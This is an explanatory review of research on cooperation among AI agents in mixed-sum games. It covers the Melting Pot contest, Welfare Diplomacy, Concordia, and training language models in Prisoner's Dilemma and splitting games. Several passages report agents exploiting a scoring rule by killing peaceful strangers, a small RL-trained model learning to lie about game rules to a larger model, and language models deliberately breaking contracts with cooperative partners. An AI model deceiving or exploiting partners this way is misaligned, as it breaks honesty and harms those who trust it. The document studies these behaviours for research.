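In 2023, the Cooperative AI Foundation, Google DeepMind and MIT invited researchers to submit agents to a contest based on Melting Pot, with $10,000 in prizes. It was part of NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. According to the foundation's *Cooperative AI Contest* page, the aim was to advance "cooperative intelligence", an agent's ability to pursue its own goals while also benefiting the group, in many environments and with many kinds of partner. The agents were supposed to cooperate while staying hard for antisocial players to exploit.

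*Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) reports that more than 600 people in over 100 teams took part in the contest. The winning team's agents did not learn but followed hand-written rules, which included attacking strangers.

### Four games and three phases

The organisers chose four mixed-sum games.

| Game | Players | Source of conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma in the Matrix | 8 | Defecting on a cooperator pays 5, mutual cooperation 3 |
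| Clean Up | 7 | Cleaning the river earns nothing but makes apples grow |
| Allelopathic Harvest | 16 | Players prefer different berries but gain by planting the same kind |
| Territory: Rooms | 9 | Players can break into each other's rooms and take their walls |

In Allelopathic Harvest, berries ripen faster when more plants share their colour. Under the rules Agapiou and colleagues give, a field of one colour ripens three times as fast as an even mix of three colours. But half the players get 2 points for a red berry and 1 for any other, while the other half prefer green. Planting also takes time that a player could spend eating.

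The contest had three phases.

| Phase | Scenarios | Episodes per scenario | Teams | Teams above the best earlier baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development | 22 public | 4 | 73 | 8 |
| Practice | 12 of the held-out ones | 20 | 23 | 8 |
| Final | All 51 held-out | 80 | 23 | 8 |

During development, entrants could study the code of the public scenarios and submit agents twice a day. In the practice phase, they saw their agents' scores on 12 held-out scenarios, which made up almost a quarter of the final test. They could not see the bots' code, but they could still revise their agents. Each team then chose up to three entries for the final, and its best one counted. Tešić and colleagues note that eight weaker entries played only 20 episodes of each scenario in the final.

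In each scenario, a score of 0 matched the worst earlier baseline and 1 matched the best, and entries could score above 1. AIcrowd, which hosted the contest, says it averaged the scenario scores within each game and then averaged the results across the four games.

### The winning rules

The *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report* describes the separate rules that the winning team, Marlshmallows, wrote for each game. The team's rules for Territory depended on telling teammates from strangers. At the start, each agent turned and fired its painting beam in a fixed sequence. If a neighbour didn't do the same, the agent treated it as a stranger.

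An agent could usually see only four of the other eight players at the start, so two agents that met later fired their painting beams as a greeting. A teammate never needed to greet more than eight players, so an agent treated anyone who fired more than eight times as a stranger.

The agents then painted walls that were unclaimed or belonged to strangers. From step 70, they broke through walls to reach more. They hunted any stranger within reach, stayed out of its line of fire and used the delay before it could shoot again. Agents retreated when injured.

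In Clean Up, the agents first lined up along a wall. At step 35, the two nearest the water became cleaners and the others went to eat apples. A cleaner left to eat if it had seen no dirt for 20 steps, or if it had seen enough other players in the water. The threshold was two players for one cleaner and three for the other, so they didn't both leave at once. The agents would clean if necessary, but they let strangers do it when they could.

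In Allelopathic Harvest, the agents ate the nearest ripe berry. If there were none, they turned other plants red, and they zapped green players that came within range.

The rules for the Prisoner's Dilemma were the simplest. An agent collected red resources, which stand for defection, whenever it could see any, then approached the nearest available player without checking whether it was a teammate. Two copies of the agent that both defect get 1 point each, instead of the 3 each they would get by cooperating.

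Trivedi and colleagues attribute the success of these rules to repeated refinement. The team could watch a policy play, find a weakness and correct it directly. Trivedi and colleagues think trained agents might have had an advantage if the games had been harder to understand.

Another leading team, monkey_king, wrote less hostile rules by hand. Its agent for the Prisoner's Dilemma sought cooperation and switched to defection only after others had defected repeatedly. In Territory, its agents guarded their own rooms for the first 100 steps and repainted a neighbour's walls if that neighbour had painted theirs. They invaded other rooms only after step 200, and only if most of the walls there were unclaimed.

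### Training the leading learned entries

The second-place team trained its agents but also gave them hand-written rules (Qin, Deng and Deng, 2024, *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Toward Mixed-Motivation Collaboration*). The team labelled images from 1,000 steps of play and trained a network to recognise what each square contained. A second network, which had a memory of what the agent had seen earlier, estimated the value of each action.

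To encourage teamwork, they trained the agents on the group's total reward:

Q_total = Q₁ + Q₂ + … + Qₙ

where Qᵢ is agent i's estimate for its own action. Training corrects the sum, but each agent can still choose its own action during a match by picking the one with the highest Qᵢ.

Qin and colleagues also added simple scripted players to the training groups. Four learning agents trained with one scripted player in Clean Up, seven with one in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and six with two in Allelopathic Harvest. In Territory, one agent trained alone.

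This team also used signals to recognise teammates. In Territory, its agents began by painting only the middle wall on each of the four sides. In Allelopathic Harvest, they were meant to identify themselves by turning blue, but the team had swapped the codes for red and blue and discovered the mistake only on the last day. The entry did badly in that game and well in Clean Up and Territory.

Two other leading teams mainly changed the rewards. Tess-v1 gave its agents a reward of 0.75 for painting a wall in Territory and 1 for killing another player. In Clean Up, it rewarded recent cleaners whenever anyone ate an apple, so that they would learn where cleaning helped most.

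MeltingTeam trained its Territory agents in stages. First, one agent learned to explore and claim walls while the other eight players stood idle. Then two agents learned together among seven idle players, with rewards for zapping others and penalties for being hit. Adding a third or fourth learner helped only slightly.

For the Prisoner's Dilemma, MeltingTeam gave its agents a training reward of 3 for mutual cooperation and nothing for any other result. The team thought it would be better to cooperate with teammates and defect against strangers, but its agents couldn't use the images to tell which was which. Qin and colleagues had the same aim in this game. Several teams independently concluded that their agents should treat strangers worse than teammates, which suggests that the scoring rule encouraged this.

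### What the top entries were good at

Trivedi and colleagues analysed the abilities of eight entries by labelling each scenario with its game, whether the tested agents were in the majority or the minority, and whether it called for defence or flexibility. They then used a statistical model to estimate how well each entry coped with each demand.

The winning entry was among the worst at the Prisoner's Dilemma but very good at defence, at flexibility and as a visitor in groups made up mostly of bots. These results fit its rules, under which the agents dodged attacks and changed roles but defected on each other. Mutual defection lowers scores less in visitor scenarios, where an agent rarely meets its own copies. One low-ranked entry was the best of the eight at Allelopathic Harvest.

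The estimates are informative but rough. On results kept out of the fitting, the model's average squared error was 0.025, compared with 0.042 for a prediction based only on each entry's average score and 0.012 for a less interpretable model. The winner's estimate for the Prisoner's Dilemma was low, but so were those of the other seven entries.

In a separate analysis, Tešić and colleagues estimated a 97% chance that the winning entry had the ability needed as a visitor, but only a 42% chance that it had the ability needed for reciprocity. For one entry from Team 4, the estimates were 52% and 83%.

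### Why it paid to remove a stranger

Among the top 12 teams, high scores often went with low returns for the bots, especially when a team had used hand-written rules. Trivedi and colleagues illustrate this with an episode of Territory in which two tested agents killed the only stranger and then shared the land. The scoring rule made this profitable as follows:

1. The score was the average return of the tested agents. The stranger's reward didn't count.
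2. Each painted wall paid its owner an average of 0.01 points a step, so walls held by the stranger added nothing to the score.
3. Two hits removed a player for the rest of the episode, so the stranger couldn't retaliate. All its walls became unclaimed.
4. The agents could repaint those walls. Once the paint had dried, after 25 steps, the walls earned reward that did count.
5. Killing a teammate would only have moved reward from one tested agent to another, and any walls destroyed in the attack would have lowered the average. The agents therefore did better by sharing.

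Suppose two tested agents and a stranger each hold ten walls with 1,000 steps left, and each wall will earn 10 points over that time. An attacker destroys two of its victim's walls while breaking in, and the survivors immediately repaint the other eight.

| Choice | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Stranger | Contest score before rescaling | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone keeps their own walls | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 300 |
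| The agents kill the stranger and split its walls | 139 | 139 | 0 | 139 | 278 |
| Agent 1 kills agent 2 and takes its walls | 178 | 0 | 100 | 89 | 278 |

Killing the stranger raises the score by 39% but lowers the total reward. Killing a teammate lowers both, so the agents needed a way to recognise each other.

The public scenarios gave entrants little reason to spare strangers. In all four Territory scenarios, the bots were either aggressive or idle. Killing an aggressive bot is defence, and an idle bot would have earned nothing anyway. None included a peaceful bot that looked after its own walls, so a team could write a rule to attack every stranger without seeing how it affected peaceful ones.

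Some agents took advantage of strangers without attacking them. In one Clean Up scenario, the bots started cleaning if a tested agent did. The tested agents lined up to identify their teammates, prompted the bots to clean, and then spent their time eating. According to the *Appendix*, this is not necessarily antisocial.

### Would the organisers' changes have altered the ranking?

The organisers had expected that learned agents would not exploit the difference between teammates and strangers, and they had not anticipated hand-written agents. They suggested ranking entries game by game, varying the scenarios more and using several measures of welfare.

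Ranking teams game by game, instead of averaging their scores, would probably have changed the top places. Every game had equal weight, but scores had no upper limit, so an outstanding result in one game could make up for poor results elsewhere. For example, a team scoring 2.6, 1.1, 0.5 and 0.6 would beat a team scoring 1.1, 1.2, 1.1 and 1.0 on average, by 1.2 to 1.1, despite doing worse in three of the four games. Trivedi and colleagues found that the top two teams had done extremely well in a few games and very badly in others. They chart the results for each game but don't calculate a new ranking, so it isn't clear who would have won.

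To check whether a few unusual episodes had decided the result, they dropped the highest and lowest quarters of the results and averaged the rest. The teams kept their places, although the scores were much closer. This check doesn't rule out an effect from a few unusual episodes.

The effect of more varied scenarios is harder to judge without running the entries again. The organisers suspected that the final scenarios were too similar to the public ones, which would have favoured rules refined by trial and error. The labels for social demands are another sign of limited variety. Tešić and colleagues found that choosing partners, acting under time pressure and excluding others always appeared in the same scenarios, so the results can't separate these abilities. Adding peaceful neighbours to Territory would have been useful, but agents could still have gained by killing them under the same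 scoring rule.

Counting the bots' returns would have addressed the problem directly. In the example above, suppose the score is the tested agents' average plus w times the stranger's return. Killing the stranger then raises the score only if 139 is greater than 100 + 100w, which requires w to be below 0.39. Because the bots did worst with hand-written entries, a large enough weight would probably have lowered the winner's score relative to its learned rivals. The published results don't show how large the weight would have to be for another entry to win.

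But such a measure also rewards an agent for letting an aggressive bot take its land, because the bot's return rises. The organisers wanted agents that were hard to exploit, so they would have needed to count harm to peaceful strangers differently from losses imposed on attackers.

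## Language-model agents with unfamiliar partners

The agents in the earlier sections either learned each game from scratch or followed strategies that people had written for it. A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, can play as soon as it has read the rules. Its training text includes much human writing about promises, revenge and fair shares, so it might respond sensibly to an unfamiliar partner without having practised the game.

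### Welfare Diplomacy: cooperation without defence

In 2023, the best language models cooperated fairly well with copies of themselves but didn't protect themselves from exploiters. The evidence comes from a version of the board game Diplomacy, in which seven players each run a European power, exchange private messages and move military units to capture supply centres. In the standard game, the first player to hold 18 centres wins and the others lose.

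*Welfare Diplomacy* (Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues, 2023) turned the board game Diplomacy into a mixed-sum game by changing the goal. Each year, a player earns points equal to the number of centres it holds minus the number of units it keeps. The game ends after a fixed number of years, and each player tries to collect as many points as it can.

A player with six centres and four units earns 2 points a year. If it disbands all four units, it earns 6, but a neighbour that kept its army can then take the undefended centres. Mukobi and colleagues proved for a simplified board that universal disarmament can be stable if the other players respond to an attack by seizing the attacker's centres. The proof doesn't cover disarming with two years left in the game, because an attacker may gain before the others have time to retaliate.

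To test the models, they built an exploiter that changes its behaviour twice:

1. It plays like an ordinary GPT-4 agent until the other players have ten or fewer units, or until three years have passed.
2. It then switches to a policy that learned standard Diplomacy by reinforcement learning, and captures centres.
3. When it holds more than ten centres, or when two years are left, it goes back to playing like GPT-4, disarms and collects points.

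The exploiter gives no sign of its intentions before the first switch, so the other players have to keep some defences or react quickly. The GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 agents did neither. They disarmed next to aggressive neighbours and kept attributing peaceful motives to an attacker long after the attack had begun. They earned more than random players when playing only with copies of themselves, but a single exploiter could profit from them.

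The 2023 models weren't good exploiters either. Mukobi and colleagues first prompted a language model to act as an exploiter, but it was much less effective than the reinforcement-learning policy. They ran only five games per model and one game for each set of exploiters, so the size of the exploiters' gain is uncertain.

### The Concordia contest: five settings in words

In 2024, several organisers of the Melting Pot contest ran a successor for language-model agents. In *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) report that 197 people took part and 25 teams submitted final agents. Concordia is a text-only simulator in which a program called the game master describes the situation to each player, reads the player's intended action and decides what happens next.

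All the entries used the same language model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, so that richer teams couldn't buy an advantage. The teams wrote only the code around it, which set the model's prompts, stored memories and did calculations. One entry, for example, had the model rate the possible loss from each action on a scale from 0 to 10, then chose the action with the lowest expected loss.

The organisers used five settings and varied the time, the place and the number of players.

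| Setting | What the players do | Source of conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Reality Show | Talk, then play games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken and Stag Hunt | A player can break its word |
| Pub Coordination | Friends choose a pub, which may turn out to be closed | Friends prefer different pubs |
| Haggling | Two to four fruit merchants bargain over prices | Each wants the better price, but both gain from a deal |
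| Labor Collective Action | Workers decide each day whether to strike for higher pay | A worker who stays at work earns wages while others strike |
| State Formation | Elders of two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders | Each village must contribute to a defence that helps both |

State Formation comes closest to a game with a shared enemy, but its players respond to the threat by negotiating and keeping agreements instead of fighting.

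The organisers based the background players on common human behaviour, including naive altruism, stubbornness and conditional cooperation. As in Melting Pot, the tested agents were in the majority in some scenarios and in the minority in others. Each copy of an agent also received its own life story and personality, which the agent's designers couldn't see in advance.

A language model scored each player according to the outcome. The organisers then rescaled these scores so that 0 was the worst theoretically possible result in a scenario and 1 was the best. The top of Melting Pot's scale was the best result any agent had achieved, so a score of 0.5 doesn't mean the same thing in the two contests.

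### The ranking and the final

The average score was 0.426. Agents did much better in a few scenarios, averaging close to 0.9 in one. Only five entries scored clearly higher than a simple "rational agent" the organisers included for comparison.

The organisers ranked the entries by comparing their results in each scenario and converting these into Elo ratings. The top five entries and the rational agent then played each other in a final. The table gives the ratings from each stage.

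| Agent | First stage | Final |
|---|---|---|
| taehun_cgcal | 1564 | 1561 |
| fluffyagent | 1577 | 1538 |
| Loss-aversion agent | 1562 | 1533 |
| super_agent | 1566 | 1476 |
| Rational agent (baseline) | 1477 | 1459 |
| MegaMind | 1588 | 1433 |

MegaMind, which chose among several "expert" personalities to counter each set of opponents, led the first stage but came last in the final. The winner, taehun_cgcal, looked for common ground among the other players while tracking its own expected profit.

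These results are weak evidence that MegaMind handles prepared bots well but struggles with its peers. The first stage hardly separated the top five agents. The 26-point gap between first and fifth means that the first-place agent would finish ahead of the fifth only about 54% of the time. In the final, three other ranking methods put MegaMind fourth instead of last, and all of them agreed on the first three places.

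Recognising copies of oneself had worked in the Melting Pot contest, and some teams tried it again. One team's agent detected its own clones and cooperated with them, and it came 20th out of 26 in the first stage. Another team's agent, which tried to spot groups of colluding agents and changed its strategy depending on whether it found one, came 23rd.

### Persuasion and norm enforcement

Before the contest, the organisers labelled each setting with the social skills they thought it required. They then estimated how much each skill requirement lowered the average agent's score. The estimates for persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions and discouraging antisocial behaviour were each between 10 and 20 percentage points.

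Discouraging antisocial behaviour is the skill most closely related to handling an exploiter. It means noticing that someone isn't cooperating and getting them to stop. The lowest-scoring entries were weak at this skill. The best entries differed from the rational agent mainly in persuasion.

The labels are coarse, though. The organisers' list applies persuasion to every setting except Haggling, so its estimate may partly reflect that haggling over fruit is easier for a language model than the other tasks. Following conventions applies only to Reality Show, and coordination only to Pub Coordination. The agents did score low, but it is hard to tell whether they lacked these particular skills or had some other trouble with those settings.

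The language model itself caused some of the problems. Agents lost track of their goals or said one thing and did another, and the model sometimes produced text unrelated to the task. The organisers chose Gemma 2, a small model, partly for its low cost. Although their paper appeared in December 2025, the scores show what clever code could achieve with a small model from 2024.

### What a contest in which cooperation pays can measure

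The organisers chose scenarios in which an agent does well only if it finds gains it can share with others. This fixed a fault in the Melting Pot contest, where a team could raise its score by killing peaceful strangers, but it also made the new contest a weak test of resistance to exploitation.

During development, all the background players were inclined to cooperate. The organisers included uncooperative ones in some of the 14 final scenarios to see whether the agents would adapt, but the average score pools those scenarios with the rest. Suppose two of the 14 contained exploiters. An agent that always cooperates might score 0.6 in the other twelve and nothing in those two, for an average of 0.51. An agent that also scores 0.6 in the twelve, but recognises exploiters and scores 0.3 with them, would average 0.56. Differences in bargaining skill could easily mask a gap this small.

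A partner can be stubborn without exploiting the agent. A merchant who refuses to lower a price may prevent a deal the agent wanted, but doesn't gain from the agent's loss. To measure exploitability, the organisers would have had to pair each entry with an opponent built to profit from it and report how much that opponent gained, as Mukobi and colleagues did.

### Three games for training language models

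Concordia's entrants couldn't change the language model's parameters. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, studied what happens when a model keeps learning from its rewards in mixed-sum games. They used three two-player games, each lasting ten rounds.

The first game is the Prisoner's Dilemma, with the same payoffs as in Melting Pot 2.0. The researchers called the actions A and B and left out the game's name, because the game is probably described in a language model's training data.

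In the second game, Split No-Comm, the players divide hats, books and balls without talking. Each item is worth either 1 or 10 to a player, and both players can see all the values. At least one type of item is worth more to one player than to the other, but the total value is the same for both. Each player states how many of each item it wants to keep. If the two requests exceed the supply, the players share the items in proportion to what they asked for.

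Asking for everything protects a player from getting nothing. But if both players do it, each receives half the hats and half the books, even when one values only hats and the other only books. Two players who ask for everything average 82.5 points a round, compared with 127.5 if they give each item to whoever values it more and evenly split the items they value equally.

In Trust-and-Split, two players split ten coins, the only kind of item in the game. Each player gets a different hand from rock, paper and scissors and can't see the other's. The player with the winning hand values each coin at 10, and the other values it at 1. Each player must send one message, and then both state how many coins they want. The game reveals the hands and requests before the next round.

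In a sample round, Alice holds rock and Bob holds scissors, so the coins are worth ten times as much to Alice. The table shows three ways the round could go.

| Messages and requests | Alice's reward | Bob's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Both tell the truth. Alice asks for 10 coins and Bob for none | 100 | 0 |
| Both tell the truth, then both ask for 10 coins | 50 | 5 |
| Bob claims to have paper. Alice asks for none and Bob for 10 coins | 0 | 10 |

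Bob gains only 5 points by asking for everything, or 10 by lying successfully. But on average he holds the winning hand in half the rounds. When he does, Alice leaves him all ten coins, worth 100 points, if she trusts him. If she no longer trusts him, she asks for everything and he gets 50 points. Two players who always cooperate average 50 points a round, and two who always ask for everything average 27.5.

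### How ordinary training made the models greedy

Piche and colleagues first trained small open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families by self-play, with each copy learning from its own reward. They used the standard method GRPO, which runs several games from the same starting conditions and raises the probability of the choices made in the more successful games.

Training on individual reward made all the models greedy in all three games, overriding the social habits they had picked up from human writing. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they cooperated some of the time at first and gradually stopped. In Split No-Comm, they learned to ask for everything, including items they hardly valued. In Trust-and-Split, they told each other the truth about their hands, and then each asked for all ten coins.

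The researchers then trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters against a fixed copy of GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open model from OpenAI. The small model did badly at first, but after about 50 training steps it began to take a growing share of the reward in Trust-and-Split. It had learned to misstate the rules. When it held scissors and its opponent held rock, it claimed that scissors beat rock and that it should therefore get the coins, even though both hands were known to both players. GPT-OSS-120B accepted the claim and lowered its request.

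Revealing the hands after each round doesn't expose this lie, because it is about the rule rather than the hand. GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning covered the arithmetic of the split but not the possibility that its opponent was deceiving it.

A second experiment, with OpenAI's GPT-5 nano as the fixed opponent, had a similar outcome after about 150 steps, though the researchers could afford only one run. Both opponents used a low reasoning effort and might have detected the trick with more reasoning. The small model also had the advantage of learning from thousands of rounds while its opponent stayed the same.

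### Training with Advantage Alignment

Piche and colleagues next trained the Qwen model with Advantage Alignment. When the match has gone well for the agent, this method also reinforces actions that help the opponent, and it discourages those actions when the match has gone badly. The agent played against an earlier version of itself in half of the training games and against its current version in the rest.

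The table shows the average reward per round for each pairing, with the first-named agent's reward first. In Split No-Comm, the cooperator and the greedy agent follow fixed rules. In Trust-and-Split, the cooperator is a model trained on the pair's total reward, and the greedy agent is a model trained on its own reward.

| Pairing | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|
| Two cooperators | 127.5 each | 49.9 each |
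| Two greedy agents | 82.5 each | 27.5 each |
| Cooperator, greedy agent | 68.3, 141.7 | 17.5, 50.6 |
| Two Advantage Alignment agents | 109.8 each | 41.6 each |
| Advantage Alignment, cooperator | 134.0, 102.7 | 44.9, 37.1 |
| Advantage Alignment, greedy agent | 82.0, 86.5 | 26.2, 30.0 |

Two Advantage Alignment agents earned far more than two greedy ones, and they lost very little to a greedy opponent. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they cooperated with each other and with other cooperators. Against a constant defector, they lost the first round and defected from then on.

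These agents also gave a partner a good reason to cooperate. In Split No-Comm, a partner earned 102.7 points by cooperating with them and 86.5 by being greedy, a difference of 16.2. With an agent that always cooperates, a partner earned 14.2 points more by being greedy. In Trust-and-Split, a partner earned 7.1 points more by cooperating with these agents, but 0.7 points more by being greedy with an agent that always cooperates.

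It takes only a few partners of the same kind to make Advantage Alignment worthwhile for an agent that cares only about its own score. Suppose a share r of the opponents use it and the rest are greedy. In Split No-Comm, it earns more than greed does when

109.8r + 82.0(1 − r) > 86.5r + 82.5(1 − r)

so r must exceed about 2%. In Trust-and-Split, the threshold is about 10%. As with amTFT, adding unconditional cooperators raises the threshold.

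The researchers also repeated the test that GPT-OSS-120B had failed. They froze an Advantage Alignment agent and trained a new model to maximize its own reward against that agent. The new model found no way to exploit the agent and learned to cooperate, because the agent responded to greedy play by playing greedily and returned to cooperation when its opponent did.

### How reliable the training is

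In both Split No-Comm and Trust-and-Split, two of the eight training runs failed and produced agents that were simply greedy. The averages in the table include these runs. If the two failed runs in Trust-and-Split earned 27.5 when playing with copies of themselves, the other six averaged about 46 out of a possible 50.

The failures also affect how the agents appear to treat unconditional cooperators. Piche and colleagues describe the agents as partly exploitative because they earned 134.0 in Split No-Comm and left the cooperator 102.7. A purely greedy agent leaves the cooperator only 68.3. If two of the eight agents were purely greedy, the other six left it about 114, much closer to the 127.5 it would earn with another cooperator. The same calculation for Trust-and-Split suggests that the six successful agents earned about as much as their cooperative partners.

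Both agents in each Advantage Alignment pair also came from the same training run, so their high scores may partly depend on shared habits, as the scores of Melting Pot's prosocial agents did. The cooperators and greedy agents were unfamiliar partners, because the Advantage Alignment agents hadn't trained with them.

Piche and colleagues tested which parts of the method mattered by removing them one at a time. Without the Advantage Alignment term, every run became greedy, so playing against earlier versions of itself wasn't enough to teach an agent to reciprocate. With the term but without those earlier opponents, agents still cooperated in Trust-and-Split but became greedy in Split No-Comm.

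They also tried telling an untrained model to play tit for tat. This worked in the Prisoner's Dilemma but didn't produce robust cooperation in the other two games. The training method also didn't transfer easily to another model, Olmo 3. With the same settings, all three runs broke down and the model began to produce malformed text.

### Newer models with scripted partners

Models from 2025 and 2026 are much less trusting than those that played Welfare Diplomacy. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models on 38 games. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the opponents included 13 fixed strategies, such as always cooperating, always defecting, Tit for Tat and Grim. The models were told that most matches would last ten rounds, and the moves were labelled with neutral letters instead of "cooperate" and "defect".

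Affonso calculated how often each model cooperated after its opponent had cooperated and after its opponent had defected. The table shows some of these rates, pooled across several cooperation games. A model that always copied its opponent would score 100% and 0%.

| Model | After cooperation | After defection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.5% | 2.8% |
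| GPT-4.1 | 72.2% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% |

The first four reciprocate. Gemini 3 Flash almost never forgives, so one accidental defection would probably end its cooperation with another reciprocator. Llama cooperates slightly more with opponents that have just defected, which gives them a reason to keep defecting.

In a simple game, GPT-5 Nano defects almost regardless of what its opponent does. But it was one of the two models that a small trained agent exploited in Trust-and-Split, so defecting by default evidently didn't protect it from false claims in conversation.

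Affonso also reports overall cooperation rates, from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, but these are harder to interpret. The nine most advanced models played only fixed strategies, while the other 16 also played each other. A reciprocator's overall rate depends on how often its opponents cooperate, so differences between the two groups may partly reflect their different opponents. The advanced models also played only one match against each strategy in each game, so their individual rates are imprecise.

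### Generous and extortionate partners

de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, used a smaller set of opponents with more repetitions. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 each played 180 matches of the Prisoner's Dilemma, with 20 rounds per match. Half of their opponents were generous, meaning that they always rewarded cooperation and often forgave defection. The other half were extortionate and cooperated just enough to make cooperating with them worthwhile.

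The models cooperated in 91.2% of rounds with generous partners and 17.7% with extortionate ones. They therefore told the two apart, but refusing to cooperate with a fixed extortioner lowers a player's own score, so the 17.7% isn't necessarily a success. Refusal could help against an opponent that was still learning, because that opponent would have to offer better terms, but the scripted opponents in this study never changed strategy.

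The researchers also told the models that their opponent had a cooperative reputation, a competitive one or none, regardless of how the opponent actually played. The models cooperated in 61.9% of rounds with a supposedly cooperative opponent but only 41.5% with a supposedly competitive one. False information about a stranger can therefore make both players lose some of the gains from cooperation.

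The models differed most in the last round. With generous partners, Claude always cooperated and GPT-5.2 always defected. Gemini always cooperated with partners that had a good reputation, but only sometimes with those that had a bad one.

Affonso found that Gemini 3 Pro never cooperated in round ten, the last round, while Claude Opus 4.6 did so 56.9% of the time. The 56.9% includes matches against opponents that were already defecting, so Claude probably cooperated more often with partners who had cooperated until then. An agent loses points by cooperating in the last round, but a person choosing a reliable business partner would prefer an agent that does.

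### Cooperation outside the repeated game

Language models can cooperate much less when the opponent has less chance to respond. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six recent models on four social dilemmas, including the Prisoner's Dilemma. All six always defected when they played only once. Repeating the game led to cooperation, but much less of it when the other players varied.

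Two other arrangements worked better. In one, players could sign contracts that made payments depend on what each player did. In the other, they could let a mediator act for them, following a plan they all knew in advance. The plan could be, for instance, to cooperate only if every player had chosen to use the mediator. Both arrangements protect a cooperator from exploitation without requiring it to work out what kind of partner it has.

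A contract helps less if the agents can break it. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026), language models acted as customers and suppliers who negotiated an agreement and then decided whether to keep it. They earned high rewards by frequently breaking their agreements with cooperative partners. They did so just as consistently when the terms were easy to meet, so difficult terms weren't the cause. A preliminary analysis of their reasoning classed 93.6% of the customers' violations as deliberate, compared with 55.6% of the suppliers'.

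The models were much better at dealing with an opponent that broke the agreement immediately. They stopped cooperating in 89.5–100% of the relevant games, although Claude Opus 5 was slow to withdraw and lost 19.6 points as a supplier before it did. Their main weakness in this setting was that they often exploited partners who had kept their word, which is almost the opposite of the weakness in Welfare Diplomacy.
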